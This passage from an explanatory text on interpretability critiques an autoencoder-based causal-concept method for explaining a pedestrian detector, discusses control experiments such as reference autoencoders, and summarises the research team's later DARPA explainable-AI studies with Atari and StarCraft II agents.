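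Zero is a sensible choice because, with the sparsity penalty, most concepts are absent from many photographs. Zero is therefore a common value for each channel by itself, even if the combination is new. A quick check after switching off a concept is to decode the altered code and encode the result again. If the concept stays near zero and the other channels keep their values, the decoder and encoder are at least consistent about what the altered activations contain. If the concept becomes active again, or other channels change a great deal, the measured effect should not be trusted.

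Another option is to replace the feature image with one from a different photograph, much as Braun and colleagues swapped the values of a direction between texts. The inserted values are realistic, although they may not fit the rest of the scene. If zeroing and replacement have similar effects, the result is probably not an artifact of either method.

The score depends on the effect of setting a concept to high as well as to low, but the experiment only sets concepts to zero. The probabilities for high concepts have to come from photographs in which the concept happens to be high, which is observation rather than intervention. They are correct only if the diagram includes every common cause of the concept and the output.

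The diagram treats the shallowest concepts as independent of each other once the class label is known, which is doubtful. Two photographs labeled "pedestrian" can differ in brightness and clutter, and a cluttered street will tend to activate many edge concepts together. The model's estimate of one concept's effect then includes effects that belong to another. Random zeroing reduces this problem for low values but not for high ones.

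### What averages and bins leave out

Harradon and colleagues average each feature image to keep the Bayesian network small enough to fit. The average doesn't record where a feature appears, so a concept's variable has the same value whether a head is at the top of a body or at its feet, although a good pedestrian detector should respond differently to the two. They say they intend to improve on this.

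Averaging also breaks the causal chain, which holds only for complete codes. Suppose a feature image has sixteen positions. In one photograph, four positions have the value 1, and in another, a single position has the value 4. All other positions are 0, so the average is 0.25 in both. If the next layer subtracts 2 from each value and replaces negative results with zero, it outputs only zeros for the first photograph but a single 2 for the second. If an earlier concept determines which pattern appears, switching it off changes the later layer without changing the average in between. The diagram has no arrow that skips a level, so the fitted model will attribute the change to something else or treat it as noise.

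Binning has a similar effect. If the boundary between low and high is at 0.3, a fall from 0.9 to 0.4 leaves the variable unchanged, and so does a fall from 0.2 to zero. The loss is likely to be worst for shallow concepts, because their influence passes through averaging and binning at every later level. This is another possible reason for the low scores at levels 0 and 1.

A direct measurement avoids these problems. One can run a photograph through the autoencoded network, switch off a single concept, and subtract the new probability from the old one. With fourteen concepts, this takes fourteen additional runs per photograph. This method uses the complete codes, needs no bins, and shows whether the concept raised or lowered the probability. One can use the Bayesian network to answer other questions without new runs, such as which shallow concepts make the outline concept more likely. Comparing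 its results with the direct effects would show whether they are right, but Harradon and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

They suggest variational autoencoders as a better way to get variables. These would compress a layer into a list of numbers with no spatial grid, so they wouldn't need to average. The list would probably be longer, which would make the tables larger, so they also propose learning from the data which arrows the diagram can omit.

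### Effects in the altered network

The 2018 experiment measured all its effects in the autoencoded network. Experiments on the codes therefore cannot reveal the influence of anything an autoencoder has discarded. The remaining concepts may also have larger effects there than in the target network, even if the deep loss is low.

One check is to repeat each intervention with the reconstruction error added back, although the stored error may contain part of the concept being removed. If the two results differ greatly, the effects may depend on information the autoencoder lost.

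Editing the photograph is a more independent check, because the result can go through the unmodified target network. Suppose the list gives feet an effect of 0.0007. An experimenter could paint out the feet in a hundred photographs and measure how far the target network's pedestrian probability falls. A fall of 0.2 would show that the explanation is wrong, or that the concept isn't really "feet". This would also test Harradon and colleagues' formal condition for a good set of concepts, which is that the concept model must correctly predict the effects of changes to the input. They report no such experiment.

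A painted patch may look unnatural, and the network may react to the patch rather than to the missing feet. Changes made to the input can also mislead people when they draw conclusions about higher-level changes, as Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) note in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. They use the example of a system that fails to detect a pedestrian. A helpful explanation might be that brighter clothing would have changed the result, but the system's input consists of pixels. It would be best to use several kinds of edit and compare the averages with those for equally large patches elsewhere in the photographs.

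### Concepts that come from the autoencoder

A concept can affect the target network's answer even if the network has not singled out that concept itself. The smoothness and sparsity penalties favour tidy, connected feature images, and photographs of people contain heads and outlines whatever network processes them. An autoencoder might therefore produce a recognisable "head" channel from activations in which the target network has not singled out heads. Switching the channel off would still change the answer, because that removes part of the signal.

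*Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2020) proposes a control for a related method, which trains a decoder to turn a classifier's activations back into pictures. A blurred handle in such a picture could mean that the classifier ignores the details of handles or that the decoder is poor at drawing them. Schneider and Vlachos therefore also train a *reference autoencoder* with the same architecture, but its encoder learns to reproduce the pictures instead of classifying them. They argue that only differences between the two reconstructions can be attributed to the classifier.

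A simplified case shows how comparing a classifier with the reference autoencoder can indicate what the classifier uses. Suppose pictures vary independently in brightness, with a variance of 4, and in shape, with a variance of 1, and the code has room for only one number. The reference autoencoder will store brightness, because this leaves an error of only 1. A classifier that sorts pictures by shape will store shape, which leaves an error of 4. Its reconstruction is therefore worse overall than the reference's, but more accurate in shape.

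In the experiments they describe in detail, Schneider and Vlachos used the 70,000 pictures of Fashion-MNIST and a small VGG-type network. The fine texture of handbags was missing from both the reconstruction based on the classifier's activations and the one from the reference autoencoder, so one cannot infer anything about the classifier from its absence. The reference autoencoder reproduced the bags' shades of grey, whereas the reconstruction from the classifier's activations showed more typical bags with less accurate shades. They conclude that the classifier does not use exact shades to recognise these objects. In another example, the classifier mistook a sandal for a sneaker. At one of the deeper layers, the reconstruction from its activations no longer showed the gaps between the straps, while the reference still showed a sandal.

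Schneider and Vlachos also trained new classifiers on the two sets of reconstructions. The classifier trained on reconstructions from the original classifier's activations did better, although the reference reconstructions were closer to the original images. The activations had evidently kept what was useful for the task. A longer account, *Explaining classifiers by constructing familiar concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022), adds a user study in which people without expertise could identify concepts that a classifier kept or discarded.

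The control is imperfect because the reference encoder and decoder learn together and can adapt to each other, while the other decoder is trained on the output of a frozen encoder. Some of the additional blur may therefore come from information that is present in the activations but hard for the decoder to extract. Schneider and Vlachos point out that the absence of a difference is also ambiguous, since the explanation method may be of little value, or the two networks may have learned similar features because these are useful for many tasks.

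For the 2018 method, the equivalent would be to keep the autoencoder, its penalties and the photographs the same, and change only the network that supplies the activations. The replacement could be a network with the same layers that had learned to reconstruct photographs, or an untrained network with random weights. If people recognised just as many heads and outlines in the untrained network's codes, the recognisable concepts would be poor evidence of what training had taught the pedestrian detector. Ideally, the people judging the feature images would not know which network each one came from.

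In a control network with random weights, a few simple concepts would probably still appear at the shallowest site, because random filters respond to edges and patches of brightness. Finding an edge concept there would therefore not be evidence of learning, although the trained network might still use edges. The deep loss may also constrain the autoencoder much less than it does in the trained network. An untrained network may give nearly the same probabilities for every photograph, so almost any reconstruction would preserve its output. A fair comparison could use the shallow loss alone for both networks, or train a new final layer on top of the random ones so that the output depends on the photograph.

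The effects also need a control, because removing any substantial part of a layer's signal is likely to change the output somewhat. For each concept, an experimenter could measure how much the decoded activations change when the concept is switched off, then make a change of the same size in a random direction. A network may be insensitive to most random directions, so a stricter control would use the difference between the activations for two real photographs, scaled to the same size. If removing a concept affects the output much more than either of these changes, the network is more likely to be using that concept. Neither Harradon and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report such a control.

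### What the team did next

The 2018 experiment was part of a larger project for the DARPA programme, which started in May 2017 with eleven teams developing explainable systems. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha call the Charles River Analytics team's approach CAMEL, short for "causal models to explain learning". The team was to find out how a system represents concepts from the user's field, include or remove those concepts in experiments, fit a causal model to the results, and present the explanation as a narrative. Gunning and Aha cite the 2018 paper for its demonstration on pedestrian detection. However, they call the concepts "user-defined", which differs from letting an autoencoder find them and naming them afterwards.

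The team then trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar, in which a player collects points while avoiding enemies. The agent performed much worse after small changes to the game, such as the removal of an enemy. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021), the explanation consists of the agent's error in predicting its own score, the distance between the current situation and the nearest training example, and the agent's results in slightly altered games. The team measured the distance in the network's second-to-last layer, without an autoencoder. In a study with eighteen participants, people rated the interface significantly higher as an aid to understanding the agent when it included the explanation. Average trust was 3.32 with the explanation and 2.6 without it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The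 team calls the increase in trust significant in the abstract, but the reported test does not support this (p = 0.058). With the explanation, people were hardly better at predicting how well the agent would play.

The final study used a small scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants defended a base with two groups of soldiers and could hand one group over to an AI agent, which the team had designed to fail in about a third of the attacks. Druce and colleagues report that CAMEL's explanations improved participants' understanding of the agent and their results in the game, and that they found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations. Some participants learned to position their own soldiers to prevent the conditions that led to failures.

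The causal model in this study related the agent's actions to features of the game, such as the number of enemies in part of the map and the soldiers' health. Players already understood these variables, so nobody had to extract concepts from the network or guess their names. Druce and colleagues do not describe a stack of autoencoders, and they mention activations from intermediate layers only as something that might make a future causal model more accurate.
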